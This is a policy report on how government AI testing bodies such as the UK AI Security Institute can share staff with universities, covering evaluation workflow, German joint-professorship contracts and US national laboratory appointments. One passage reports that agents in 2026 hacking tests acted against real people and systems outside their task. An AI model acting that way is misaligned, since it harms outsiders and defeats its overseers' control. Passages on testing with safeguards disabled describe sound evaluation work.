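# Dual affiliation between government laboratories and universities in building public capacity for AI safety

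## Dual affiliation and what a public body needs to test frontier AI

Dual affiliation means that a researcher or a whole laboratory belongs to both a government research body and a university. The practice is old in physics and medicine, where governments own expensive equipment and universities train the people who can use it. It became a practical question in artificial intelligence in 2023, when governments began to set up offices that test the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities. Those offices compete for researchers with universities, and with AI companies that can pay more. Countries link government research to universities in different ways. In Germany a research centre and a university can appoint a professor together, France runs laboratories with several parent institutions, and the United States pays universities, among others, to manage its national laboratories.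 Britain, Canada, Singapore and the US testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have each had to decide how closely to tie an AI testing body to universities.

### Three forms, and some things that resemble them

Formal attachment to more than one institution is common in science. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, traced such affiliations through 22 million articles by 15 million authors in 40 countries. The share of authors with more than one affiliation rose from around 10% in 1996 to 16% in 2019. About 60% of these pairings join two academic institutions, so at most a minority involve government laboratories. The figures also rely on the affiliations that authors list on their papers, which may be salaried posts or courtesy appointments.

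For staffing a public laboratory, dual affiliation takes three basic forms, which differ in who employs the researcher. In the first, the joint appointment, one person holds posts at both the laboratory and a university under a contract that sets out who pays, who directs the work and how the researcher's week is divided.

In the second form, the laboratory itself is affiliated with both a national research body and a university, which found it together, share its costs and agree on its director. Its staff have different employers, so two colleagues at neighbouring desks may have different salary scales and rules on outside work. The French mixed research unit is the standard example.

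The third form is a government laboratory that a university runs under contract. The government owns the site and sets the mission, and the university hires the staff and manages the work, as the University of California does at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy. The management contract links the laboratory to the university, but a scientist there might never teach or hold a faculty post. A researcher who also wants a professorship needs a joint appointment.

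Four other arrangements resemble dual affiliation, but none gives two institutions a lasting claim on the same person's work. A grant pays for a project, and the recipient still works only for the university. A consultant sells days of advice. An honorary title may bring library access, but usually no salary or duties. A secondment moves someone to another body for a fixed time, after which they return to their first employer.

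These arrangements are harder to separate in practice, especially consulting and employment. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019), a study of professors who also work for companies, reports that the usual pattern was once one day a week of consulting plus the summer. Splits of 50/50 had since become common, and some professors spent one day a week at the university and four at the company. Even some who still consulted one day a week had signed employee contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms. Hours alone therefore do not distinguish a consultant from a joint appointee, so one has to read the contract. The term "dual affiliation" also varies in meaning. Annotators for *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of company influence on language research, used it for people at both a university and a company, whereas here it means people at both a government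 laboratory and a university.

Researchers seek second affiliations for equipment, money and contacts, and universities can offer them to climb rankings. Hottenrott and colleagues point out that a simple ranking credits an article to every institution its authors list, even if an author's main job is elsewhere. A second affiliation on a paper is therefore weak evidence that the second institution got much of the person's time. Governments hope for the benefit that *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (2025) attributes to "bridging persons", who coordinate research and exchange knowledge between different kinds of organisation.

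### One evaluation from start to finish

Following a single test is the easiest way to see what a government would want such people for. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no agreed boundary, as the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged. That policy paper, which founded the first state testing body, used the cutting edge of the technology as a working definition. The body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its staff have chosen models that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide, and they acknowledge that this could miss a risky system.

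A pre-deployment evaluation tests a frontier model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release. The following account draws mainly on *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute's staff wrote before the institute was renamed. The paper describes a pilot approach that they expected to change.

Testing begins with a negotiated agreement, because UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In autumn 2026 it lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to put US reviews first. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) quotes no promise of a law requiring testing, though the responsible minister would not rule one out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026),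 in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the usual terms and documents: non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and rules on what the tester may do. The tester needs enough standing for a company to grant access, and enough legal skill to avoid signing away the freedom to report at the end.

Testers also need more access than the public has. The public version of a model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, and a user who later breaks the safeguards would get the answer. UK AISI therefore wants a version trained only to be helpful, alongside the version due for release. It also wants to switch the safeguards off and on, to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and to talk with the developer's own testers, who know which techniques bring out the model's abilities. Companies have reason to hesitate,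 because a tester with all this access learns how to get around the defences, so a public body needs secure premises as well as model access. UK AISI splits its staff into groups that see only what they need, and gives each company and each exercise a code name. For closed models, RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has drawn up a matrix of access types and the security risks of each.

Test design has to be largely complete before the model arrives. The team first works out a path from an ability to a harm, for instance from skill at coding to an attack on a power grid. It then picks tasks along that path, decides how to score them, and measures how novices, experts or older models do on the same tasks, since a score means little without a comparison. Reviewers approve the methods and a draft of the report, including the expected form of its claims, before anyone touches the new model.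 The team leaves only the final prompts and settings until after the model arrives. It also keeps the tasks it uses for tuning separate from those it uses for scoring, because otherwise it would overstate what the model can do.

This step depends most on skilled people, and it needs an unusual mix of them. Machine-learning engineers build the tests, but a chemist or security specialist has to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Universities can probably also contribute most here, since few ministries employ experimental chemists they can spare for a fortnight.

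The runs then proceed in tiers, starting with automated tests. These include banks of questions that another model grades against experts' marking rules, and tasks in which the model acts as an agent with tools. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff add hand-made attacks and some probing by experts, which takes another week or two. The heaviest tier can last several weeks. It may include a study of human uplift, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with existing tools such as internet search, to measure what the model adds. The AI Security Institute published an example of model testing in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview for hacking ability, first on short puzzles that hide a "flag" in a target system and then on simulated networks that require an attack in many steps.

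This testing depends on time as much as computing power. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the institute's own estimates, a week is enough to run the automated tests but barely enough to check and write up the results. This is a weakness because the automated tests determine whether longer ones are run, and the institute's staff do not know how often an automated test misses a danger that a longer one would find. Testing just before release may also be too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge during development.

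The runs also need secure premises because the model may do harm during the test. In July 2026 some agents in UK AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and systems outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, and began to monitor runs as they happened. By October it had resumed most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A university department would have to build the same controls to run the same tests.

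The report goes first to the developer, early enough for it to repair its safeguards. The tester needs people who can defend the findings technically, and it needs to protect its tests. A company that records the questions could train its next model on them, so UK AISI seeks guarantees that developers will not log its queries. It had not decided how to tell a developer about a finding that involves national security.

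Finally, a public body needs the freedom to report its results. techUK (2024), a British trade association, described UK AISI's policy as releasing selected results while keeping its methods confidential, with limits on proprietary and security-sensitive material. Canada's institute has since argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, with exceptions for weapons-related data, hacking datasets and ways around safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). UK AISI does not declare any system safe, and the developer decides whether to release it, so the public value of its testing depends heavily on what it is free to report.

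### Why governments built institutes in 2023

Before 2023, most tests of this kind took place inside the companies that made the models. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's founding paper said that company tests followed no common standard and that nobody outside could verify them. The release of ChatGPT had surprised ministers, and the paper made minimising surprise from further advances the institute's mission. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in early 2024 (Kore and Dhawan, *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*). An international network founded in 2024 now has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union.

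Universities already studied AI safety, but limits on what they can test help explain the need for a new kind of body. They have the expertise and a tradition of publishing, but developers seldom give academics access to unreleased models, and the UK paper itself expressed regret that development was too often out of academics' reach. Universities also cannot easily test for national security risks, because doing so requires secret knowledge about threats. An open campus is an awkward place to keep a model with its safeguards off.

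A ministry has the secrets, the buildings and the standing to negotiate, but it lacks technical staff. Kore and Dhawan report that several institutes have struggled to attract and keep such staff against much higher offers from companies, and that some have explored joint appointments with universities, sabbaticals from industry and rotating fellowships. By autumn 2026, however, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top talent into government at lower salaries than the private sector pays. Britain gave that institute unusual freedom and money, and a smaller state may be unable to do the same.

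Companies could fill the gap, and the UK government planned from the start to borrow their staff on secondment. This creates a conflict of interest, because a secondee who expects to return to a developer has a stake in how well its model does. A professor seems like a safer choice, but many computing professors now hold company posts, so a government would have to check for the same conflict.

### Four questions for every arrangement

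The first question about any arrangement is who can stop a finding from being published. It may be a minister, a university's lawyers, or the developer through a clause in the access agreement. UK AISI is a directorate of a ministry. When it wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office published the letter the next day. In that case the finding became public, and *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". An academic can ordinarily publish without asking a minister, but a second post at a university helps only if the government contract and the non-disclosure agreement preserve that right.

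A dual post might keep a good researcher in public service because they would not have to give up their university laboratory, students and title. It might equally make it easier to leave, with the time spent on government work shrinking year by year. The two employers can also make competing demands on the same hours, which is known as a conflict of commitment.

A public body testing frontier AI needs access to computing power and unreleased models. Computing power can come through a university. For example, the British government promised its institute priority access to a national research resource that includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at Bristol. Access to an unreleased model comes from the developer, and a university affiliation probably does little to help a public body get it.

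Of the four questions, whether outsiders can trust the result is the hardest to answer from documents. UK AISI's staff argue that outside evaluators are legitimate because they have no conflict of interest, yet the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests and keeps its methods partly secret, so few others can repeat its work. A second affiliation could bring in a colleague with no reason to please the ministry, but it could also add another conflict of interest if the university takes money from the same developers.

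## German joint professorships

German universities and public research centres usually share researchers through joint professorships (*gemeinsame Berufungen*). The researcher holds a chair at the university and a leading or research post at the centre, which is usually nearby. The two institutions choose the person together and split the cost and the legal responsibility.

Joint professorships exist because German public research is divided between universities and separate research centres. The sixteen states run most of the universities. Much other research takes place in centres that belong to four national organisations, which the federal and state governments fund together. The Helmholtz Association runs large centres with expensive equipment, the Fraunhofer Society does applied research, the Max Planck Society does basic research, and the Leibniz Association is a varied group of institutes.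 Their centres can offer equipment and long-term funding, but as a rule they cannot appoint professors or award doctorates. A university can do both, and in return it gains specialised courses and access to laboratories that it could not pay for alone.

The official guide to joint professorships is *Gemeinsame Berufungen von leitenden Wissenschaftlerinnen und Wissenschaftlern durch Hochschulen und außerhochschulische Forschungseinrichtungen* (2014), by the Joint Science Conference (GWK), the body in which the federal and state governments coordinate research funding. It includes a model agreement for the two institutions to adapt. The GWK supports its favourable view of joint professorships with the results of the Excellence Initiative, a national funding competition for universities. Scientists from the four organisations took part in 38 of the 43 research clusters and 37 of the 43 graduate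 schools that won money for 2011 to 2017, very often through a joint professorship. It is hard to say whether these links caused the success, since strong universities and strong research centres tend to seek each other out.

### One hiring procedure, two vetoes

Under the model agreement, either institution can propose a joint professorship, and the two begin by discussing what each wants from it. The university must have a suitable post in its budget. The partners then set up one appointment committee, or two committees that normally meet together. They agree on an advertisement and publish it in both names. Applications go to both sides at the same time, and the committee draws up a list of three names if enough good candidates have applied.

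The centre's governing bodies vote on the list of candidates, and then the university's bodies do. In some states the list then goes to the science ministry. If any of them disagrees, the procedure goes back one step and the committee works out a new proposal. The university or the ministry then negotiates pay, teaching and the work at the centre with the chosen candidate. The centre may attend these talks, and the agreement requires its consent. The same rules apply if the professor later receives an outside offer and asks for better terms.

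Each institution can therefore veto the appointment at any stage from the advertisement to the contract, which protects both but slows hiring. The GWK recommends using a single committee to save time. In practice, the two institutions sometimes make their selections one after the other, so the university's senate may have to vote on someone the centre has in effect already picked. The German constitution obliges a state university to give a public post to the best candidate, so it cannot simply accept the centre's choice. The committee has to judge applicants as professors and not only as future heads of a laboratory.

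### Four contracts

Once the candidate has accepted, the parties need a contract that lets one person work for two institutions. Pensions are the main complication. Most German professors are civil servants of a state, which pays their pensions out of its budget. A professor who works for a research centre still earns a state pension, so the centre normally pays the state or the university a surcharge of 30% of the salary that counts towards the pension. There are four standard contracts, three named after the places associated with them and one after the state of Thuringia.

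In the Jülich model, the university appoints the professor and immediately grants leave without pay. The centre then hires the professor under an ordinary employment contract, pays a salary modelled on the professorial pay scale, and adds the pension surcharge. The professor normally teaches two teaching hours a week during the semester. The professor keeps the civil service post during the leave, and the university lists the professor on an unfunded place in its staff plan. Rights at the university depend on state law. The model agreement lets the professor speak but not vote in university bodies, and North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, preserves the professor's membership rights except the right to vote in elections.

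Under the Berlin model, the university pays the professor's full salary and assigns the professor to the centre, which reimburses the salary and the pension surcharge. The work at the centre counts as part of the professor's main job. A separate, unpaid contract with the centre covers the professor's other rights and duties there. The professor has the same rights and obligations in university self-government as colleagues in the department but teaches much less. In a newer hybrid version, the professor also does research at the university, which provides the equipment for it, and the centre reimburses proportionally less.

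The Karlsruhe model treats the post at the centre as secondary employment. The professor holds an ordinary chair with full rights and duties, including the regular teaching load. The university pays the salary, the centre pays separately for the extra work, and the state remains responsible for the pension. The rules on secondary employment allow for about a fifth of normal working time, although a state can accept more for good reasons. They also require the professor to keep the two jobs separate in hours, place and equipment, which is awkward if the appointment is meant to bring them together.

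Under the Thuringia model, the centre is the only employer and pays the salary. After a joint hiring procedure, the university grants the person the membership status of a professor. The person must teach at least two hours a week and may use the title of university professor, but is not a civil servant and so gets no civil service pension. The GWK reports that this contract has been useful for candidates too old to enter the civil service, for people from abroad who want individually negotiated terms, and for centres whose future was too uncertain to justify a lifetime post at the university. Saxony and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania have similar laws. In Thuringia itself, most joint professors are on the Berlin model.

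The GWK counted 956 joint professorships with the four research organisations at the end of 2012, a little over 2% of all professorships in Germany and about 60% more than in 2005. They were very unevenly distributed.

| Contract, end of 2012 | Fraunhofer | Helmholtz | Max Planck | Leibniz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jülich (leave of absence) | 17 | 270 | 10 | 87 | 384 |
| Berlin (reimbursement) | 58 | 126 | 2 | 153 | 339 |
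| Karlsruhe (secondary employment) | 99 | 37 | 26 | 2 | 164 |
| Other | 0 | 19 | 6 | 44 | 69 |
| Total | 174 | 452 | 44 | 286 | 956 |

Helmholtz centres had nearly half of the joint professorships and used the Jülich model for 60% of theirs, while Fraunhofer preferred the Karlsruhe model. This is probably because a Helmholtz centre needs someone to run a large department or facility nearly full time, whereas a Fraunhofer institute benefits from a director who remains a working professor with students and a university laboratory. By 2015 the total had reached 1,173, or 3% of all German professorships, and 609 of these were at Helmholtz centres. Some universities have a much higher share than the national average. The University of Potsdam had 60 joint professors in 2012 and 110 by 2021, spread over 31 institutes.

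### What extra teaching costs

The centre pays the professor's whole salary and does not charge the university for the first two hours of teaching per week. For each additional hour, the university owes the centre 7.5% of the professor's total pay.

A hypothetical Jülich professor earns €100,000, all of which counts towards the pension. If the contract requires two hours of teaching, the centre pays the salary plus a 30% pension surcharge, €130,000 in total. If it requires four, two are above the allowance, and the university pays the centre 7.5% of the salary for each of them, or €15,000. The surcharge then applies to the remaining €85,000 and falls to €25,500, so the centre's net cost is €110,500. The two extra hours shift €19,500 a year from the centre's budget to the university and the state. Applying the 7.5% to all four hours would wrongly double the university's payment to €30,000.

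The formula also indicates how much the governments thought teaching was worth. A common full load at a German university is nine hours a week. The university would owe for seven of those hours, or 52.5% of pay, which is about right if teaching and the work around it take up half of a professor's time.

Junior professors can teach up to four hours before the university has to pay. At universities of applied sciences the free allowance is 4.5 hours, and the GWK gives a rate of 5% for each further hour. A Leibniz institute and the university can agree that up to half of the regular teaching load is free of charge, so four hours might cost the university nothing. In the Berlin model, the same sums are deducted from the refund that the centre pays.

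### When the arrangement ends early

The parties normally expect a joint professorship to last until retirement, even where the centre appoints its directors for fixed terms. It can end earlier if the director resigns from the centre, or if the centre changes its strategy, declines to renew the directorship or closes the institute. The professor's civil service post then becomes active again, and the university gets back a professor whom it may not need and for whom it may have no funded position or laboratory. German administrators call this a *Rückfall* (fallback).

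The GWK replies that this is very rare. When the number of joint professorships was approaching 1,000, it knew of fewer than ten cases since 2005. That is reassuring, but the figure covers less than ten years of posts that can last for thirty, and many of those posts were new. The longer a professor is on leave, the more likely an unforeseen change becomes.

When a professor does return to the university, the GWK's rule is that the side that caused the return bears more of the cost. If the professor resigned, the university can withdraw bonuses, provide only minimal equipment and demand a full teaching load. The partners share the remaining cost according to how much each wanted the original appointment. If the centre caused the return, it pays most of the cost, unless the university had a substantial interest in the change of strategy. If the partners cannot agree, a mediation commission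 can propose a compromise.

These recommendations help a university only if it has written them into its contracts. A 1983 agreement on the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, for example, obliges the centre to offer a returning professor a place to work, but only on request and only as long as the university cannot provide one. Heidelberg University has since divided its appointment agreements into two parts, one for the period of leave and one for a possible return. The second part normally promises only the basic salary, to make returning as unattractive as possible. The clause is understandable from the university's side, but the professor carries the risk and may have done nothing to cause the return.

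Fixed-term contracts at both institutions would remove the employers' risk. The GWK lists this option but adds that few good candidates would accept it.

### Value-added tax on a borrowed professor

The Berlin model has a tax problem that its designers did not foresee. The university lends a professor to a research centre and is reimbursed, and tax offices have treated this as the sale of a service, subject to value-added tax. Most research centres cannot reclaim the tax. At the standard rate of 19%, a centre that reimburses €130,000 a year for salary and surcharge would pay another €24,700 in tax.

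German law exempts public bodies if they act under public law and the exemption does not seriously distort competition. In November 2020 the Federal Ministry of Finance said that exempting state universities would probably distort competition, because private universities may also lend their professors to research centres. The large research organisations objected in April 2021, but the ministry kept its position in May.

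In *(Keine) Umsatzsteuerbarkeit der Gemeinsamen Berufung nach dem Berliner Modell*, a presentation at Leuphana University in Lüneburg, Ludenia (2021) accepts that the university provides a service for payment but denies that private universities compete with it. Private universities fall under the law on temporary agency work, which does not apply to civil servants. They need a licence to lend staff and can lend the same person for at most 18 months, whereas a joint professorship normally lasts until retirement. Ludenia also cites two European Court of Justice judgments holding that a merely theoretical possibility of a private firm entering a market is not potential competition.

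Ludenia also argues that any distortion would hurt the state universities. A private university and a centre can each give the professor a part-time contract, so nobody lends anyone and no tax is due. A state university cannot do this, because its professors are civil servants whom it can only assign. The point is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from the agency law, because a private university that can offer the same shared professor through two contracts is a competitor. The 18-month limit is the stronger argument, since it follows from a statute rather than from a guess about what private universities would prefer.

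Institutions have looked for contracts that avoid the question. North Rhine-Westphalia allows a university to put a professor on partial leave. Each side pays for its own share of the work, the centre adds a pension surcharge for its share, and the professor keeps full university rights. RWTH Aachen, a technical university, announced in 2021 that it would use partial leave instead of the Berlin model. This option is not available in some states because they do not allow civil servants to take partial leave.

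The Jülich model has a smaller version of the same problem, because tax auditors have treated the pension surcharge as payment for a service by the university. In 2020 the finance ministry indicated that the surcharge counts as a benefit to the professor rather than a payment to the university if the professor's contract with the centre promises a salary plus the surcharge.

### Pensions that follow different laws

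Since a constitutional reform in 2006, each state has set the pay and pensions of its own professors. Helmholtz, Fraunhofer and Max Planck centres mostly follow federal rules. A professor on the Jülich model can therefore be paid under federal rules but earn a pension under state rules, and the two may not match.

Under the new pay system, a professor's salary consists of a basic amount and performance bonuses. Permanent bonuses count towards the pension once the state has paid them for, typically, two years. On the Jülich model the professor is on unpaid leave, so the state pays nothing, and a strict reading of the law would exclude the bonuses from the pension. Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and Lower Saxony have changed their laws so that the bonuses count if the centre has paid the surcharge on them. Other states reach the same result through administrative practice, which is less secure.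 The GWK wants all states to legislate.

Even where the law has been fixed, mistakes are easy to make. If the centre raises a professor's pay without telling the university, nobody adjusts the surcharge, and the raise may not count towards the pension. Some centres pay a basic salary above the state's rate, and the difference earns no pension. Retirement ages can also differ, so a professor who reaches the federal age limit can lose the post at the centre and return to the university for the remaining months.

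Pensions are a further obstacle for candidates from abroad. A German civil service pension normally requires at least five years of service, and someone who leaves a foreign employer may also lose pension rights there. The GWK describes this gap in pension coverage as directly opposed to the aim of joint professorships. The Thuringia model has no waiting period, but only because it offers no civil service pension. Pensions might matter more than the details of bonuses in recruiting for AI testing, because many of the best candidates work in Britain or the United States.

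### Posts that exist only on paper

The GWK insists that joint professors play an active part in both institutions and does not accept purely formal appointments. Under the Jülich contract, the two are hard to tell apart, because a professor's university work can consist of only two hours of teaching a week, some examinations and an advisory voice in committees. Even then, the centre can use the title to attract candidates, and the university can list the professor on its website.

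Universities complain fairly often that joint professors leave the university off their publications, which lowers its position in rankings. They also complain that some take a job abroad or in a company without telling the university, so the leave and the civil service post continue after the reason for them has gone. Written agreements do not always help. Heidelberg University and the cancer research centre agreed to use the Berlin and Karlsruhe models as standard, but then mainly used the Jülich model and never used the Berlin one.

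In 2013 the German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments, proposed a stricter form that would give a joint professor real membership of both institutions, suitable equipment at both, and credit for each piece of work at the place where it was done. Partial leave and the hybrid Berlin model come closest to this, but they cost more because they require equipment for two laboratories. Defenders of the Jülich model can answer that a light connection is better than none. Doctoral students still get a supervisor and a place to work at the centre, and the university still gets courses that it could not otherwise offer. This defence seems right for a post that is mainly for research at the centre, provided that nobody presents it as half a professor for the university.

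### AI safety at the German Aerospace Center and at CISPA

Two Helmholtz centres do work labelled AI safety or *Sicherheit*, a German word that covers both safety and security. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has an Institute for AI Safety and Security, one of three institutes it founded between 2020 and 2022. According to Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft (2025), the institute has 95 staff, who develop methods, algorithms and computing environments for AI. It is part of DLR's transport programme and mainly aims to make systems that contain AI reliable and resistant to attack in demanding uses such as transport, energy and aerospace. It also has a network on ethics, law and society.

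This differs from the UK AI Security Institute's testing. An engineer who certifies the AI in a train knows what the system is for and looks for ways it might fail, whereas the frontier models the institute tests have no fixed use. The two jobs share some methods, such as deliberate attacks on a system, but a good record in one is weak evidence of ability in the other.

CISPA, the Helmholtz Center for Information Security, is closer to the second kind of work because it studies how computer systems are attacked and defended. It joined the Helmholtz Association in January 2019 and had 652 staff at the end of 2024, 508 of them in scientific jobs. Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft counts 262 conference papers by CISPA researchers in 2024, 77 of them at the leading conferences on security and cryptography. CISPA also works directly with AI models, including a project with the German Cancer Research Center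 that adapts powerful machine-learning models to medical images.

These figures show that Germany has a large public security centre and a mid-sized institute for safe AI applications, but not how many of the staff are joint professors, on which contracts, or whether some of them also test frontier models. The national count of joint professorships at the end of 2012 does not help either, because neither the DLR institute nor CISPA was part of Helmholtz then.

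Other institutes have further expertise that frontier testing needs. Another of the three new DLR institutes, with 64 staff, works on protecting infrastructure on land and develops sensors for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. Its specialists might be able to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. The security laboratories at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which is both a university and a Helmholtz centre, had 105 scientists in 2024, some of whom study law and economics.

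### Which contract would suit a testing body

A German body that tests frontier models, whatever its legal form, could recruit from these places, and what it gained would depend on the contract. Under the Karlsruhe model, it would get roughly one day a week of a professor's time, so the professor might be present for only one day of a test that lasts less than a week. This would suit a chemist who helps to write questions and marking rules months before a model arrives, but not the head of a testing team.

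The Jülich model is the obvious choice for the head of a new testing body, because two hours of teaching leave nearly the whole week free and the institute decides how that time is spent. But governments rename and reorganise such offices, so the body might not last, and a university that had given its head a post for life would then have to take that person back. The Thuringia model removes that risk, but the professor loses the civil service pension. The Berlin model would create the strongest tie to the university, but departmental committees would compete with urgent tests for the professor's time, and the tax question would also arise.

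Access to doctoral students is one of the main benefits of a joint professorship to a centre, but AI testing is an awkward subject for a thesis. The GWK's model agreement offers students a place to work at the centre in suitable cases. German universities require doctoral candidates to publish their theses, and a student who has spent three years on confidential tests of unreleased models may have little to publish. Joint professors could avoid this by giving students general problems, such as how to measure whether a test misses an ability that a model has, and leaving the confidential tests to permanent staff.

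The professor's freedom to publish would depend on the appointment agreement. For the Berlin model, the GWK lists matters the agreement should settle, including the transfer of results to the centre, confidentiality, and responsibility for publications based on the centre's work. A testing body could use these clauses to protect dangerous details or to withhold an embarrassing result, depending on how they are worded. Unlike in most other arrangements, the university signs the appointment agreement, so before the professor starts work it can insist on a right to publish.

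The GWK wrote its template for research institutions that the federal and state governments fund jointly. A testing unit inside a ministry or federal agency would have to negotiate its own version, with secrecy rules that ordinary research centres don't have. It would also have to wait for two sets of committees, and sometimes a ministry, to approve each appointment before work could begin.

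## US national laboratories and their joint appointments

US national laboratories share researchers with universities under lighter contracts than German laboratories do. The second institution usually does not become an employer, and the appointment ends after a fixed term. Some of the laboratories also design nuclear weapons, so their staff can judge whether an AI model would help someone build one.

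### Who owns a laboratory and who sets its work

Most of the Department of Energy's laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Stanford University runs SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California. Other contractors are companies, such as Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos in New Mexico for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos physicists are therefore not federal employees, although the government pays for most of the laboratory's work.

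These laboratories are typically federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). A federal purchasing rule, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, reserves that status for centers doing long-term research that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could do as well. An FFRDC gets unusual access to government data, staff and buildings. In return, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency.

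The *Sponsoring agreements* section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) requires a laboratory's sponsoring agreement, or the agency's own policies, to state the laboratory's purpose and whether it may work for anyone besides the sponsor. The agreement or policies must also forbid the laboratory to compete with ordinary firms for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. This ban need not apply to the parent organisation, so the University of California can bid for work that Berkeley Lab cannot. An agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor reviews the laboratory before renewing it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the review should assess whether the laboratory has kept its objectivity and independence.

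The management contracts for the Department of Energy's laboratories also serve as their sponsoring agreements. The department's standard clause, *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024), lets the contractor accept outside work within set limits, but only the department's contracting officer can place work on the contract.

Under these limits, a laboratory can test an AI model for the NNSA as part of its mission, but it can work for anyone else only if the private sector does not already offer the service. Private evaluators already sell general tests of frontier models, so the laboratories are left mainly with tests that need secret knowledge or unusual equipment.

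### A joint appointment, step by step

Los Alamos published its principles for joint appointments in a brochure, *Joint Appointments* (Hurd, Bossert and Clark, 2020), after a pilot with the New Mexico Consortium. The laboratory and a university first sign a master agreement approved by senior managers on both sides, as New Mexico Tech did in October 2018. Each appointment then needs approval from an associate laboratory director and from a department head, dean or provost. A joint management team, which usually meets twice a year, checks that expectations of each appointee are clear and that the work stays within the agreed subjects.

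The appointee remains an employee of one institution and receives pay and benefits only from there. They join an existing department or technical group at the host and may list both affiliations on papers and business cards. The post can take between 0% and 50% of their time, with exceptions for sabbaticals, and is renewable but carries no tenure. Because the home employer keeps paying pension contributions, the appointment avoids the surcharges that complicate German joint professorships. It also needs no equivalent of the German *Rückfall*, because the person stays employed by their home institution throughout and works there full time when the term ends.

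Los Alamos offers two types of joint appointment. In a basic appointment, neither institution pays the other, and a laboratory scientist might teach a course or supervise students. In a research appointment, the host reimburses the home institution for the hours worked on a funded project. Los Alamos invoices the university for laboratory staff and pays for a visiting professor through a subcontract with the professor's university.

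UW–Madison's *Incoming Joint Appointments with Federal Laboratories*, updated in August 2026, describes the same transaction from the university's side. A department explains why it needs the person and confirms that it has the money. The university's research office checks for a general agreement with the laboratory, negotiates one if necessary, and signs the individual appointment and a work order. The department then sends an offer letter, and the university pays the laboratory on invoice or in advance. If the work costs less than the advance, the laboratory refunds the difference.

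Suppose a Los Alamos scientist costs $240,000 a year in salary and benefits and spends a quarter of the year on a university project. UW–Madison notes that laboratories commonly charge no overhead on such appointments, so the university would pay $60,000. Hurd and colleagues instead describe a reduced overhead rate, which at a hypothetical 25% would raise the bill to $75,000. Either is cheap for the university, but it pays only for a share of the scientist's time, and the scientist has no lasting commitment to it.

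According to the brochure, laboratory staff can lead research proposals as university faculty when the laboratory itself would be ineligible. At Wisconsin, a joint appointment alone does not qualify them to do this. An eligible Wisconsin researcher normally has to lead the project, and the laboratory scientist takes another role. Scientists who want to bring in a grant through a second affiliation therefore have to check both institutions' rules.

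When a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology takes an affiliate appointment at a national laboratory, the procedure depends on who pays the professor's salary, according to *Standard Operating Procedure Affiliate Appointments with National Labs* (Conwell and Lieuwen, 2021). If the university continues to pay the whole salary, the professor files a conflict-of-interest disclosure, and the two institutions need no research agreement as long as nobody expects an invention. If an invention is likely but the laboratory contributes no money, they sign a $0 research agreement to settle who owns it. The university must then cover the professor's time from its own funds, because it may not charge those hours to another sponsor's project.

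If the laboratory pays the professor directly for less than a quarter of the professor's working time, Georgia Tech adjusts the appointment and the pay. For more than a quarter, the professor goes on leave of absence, and the laboratory owns what the professor invents while on leave and in its employment. Hurd and colleagues describe a gentler rule for Los Alamos, under which the laboratory and the university share ownership of inventions that their employees develop together.

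Georgia Tech's template letter for joint appointments approves a laboratory post at 0% of working time, while the professor stays at 100% at the university with no reduction in teaching. The professor gets some choice of courses and may serve on one committee instead of two. Such an appointment gives a scientist legal access to the laboratory, but it would hardly free anyone to spend three weeks testing a new AI model.

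### Whose employee first

Berkeley Lab's *Outside Employment and Consulting* (2023) requires staff to give the laboratory their "primary professional allegiance". The policy covers part-time employees and those who also hold a University of California professorship. Outside work needs prior approval if it is scientific or technical, close to the employee's laboratory work, or federally funded. Approval lasts a year. The work must take place outside laboratory hours and should not exceed 32 hours a month over a sustained period, which is about one working day a week.

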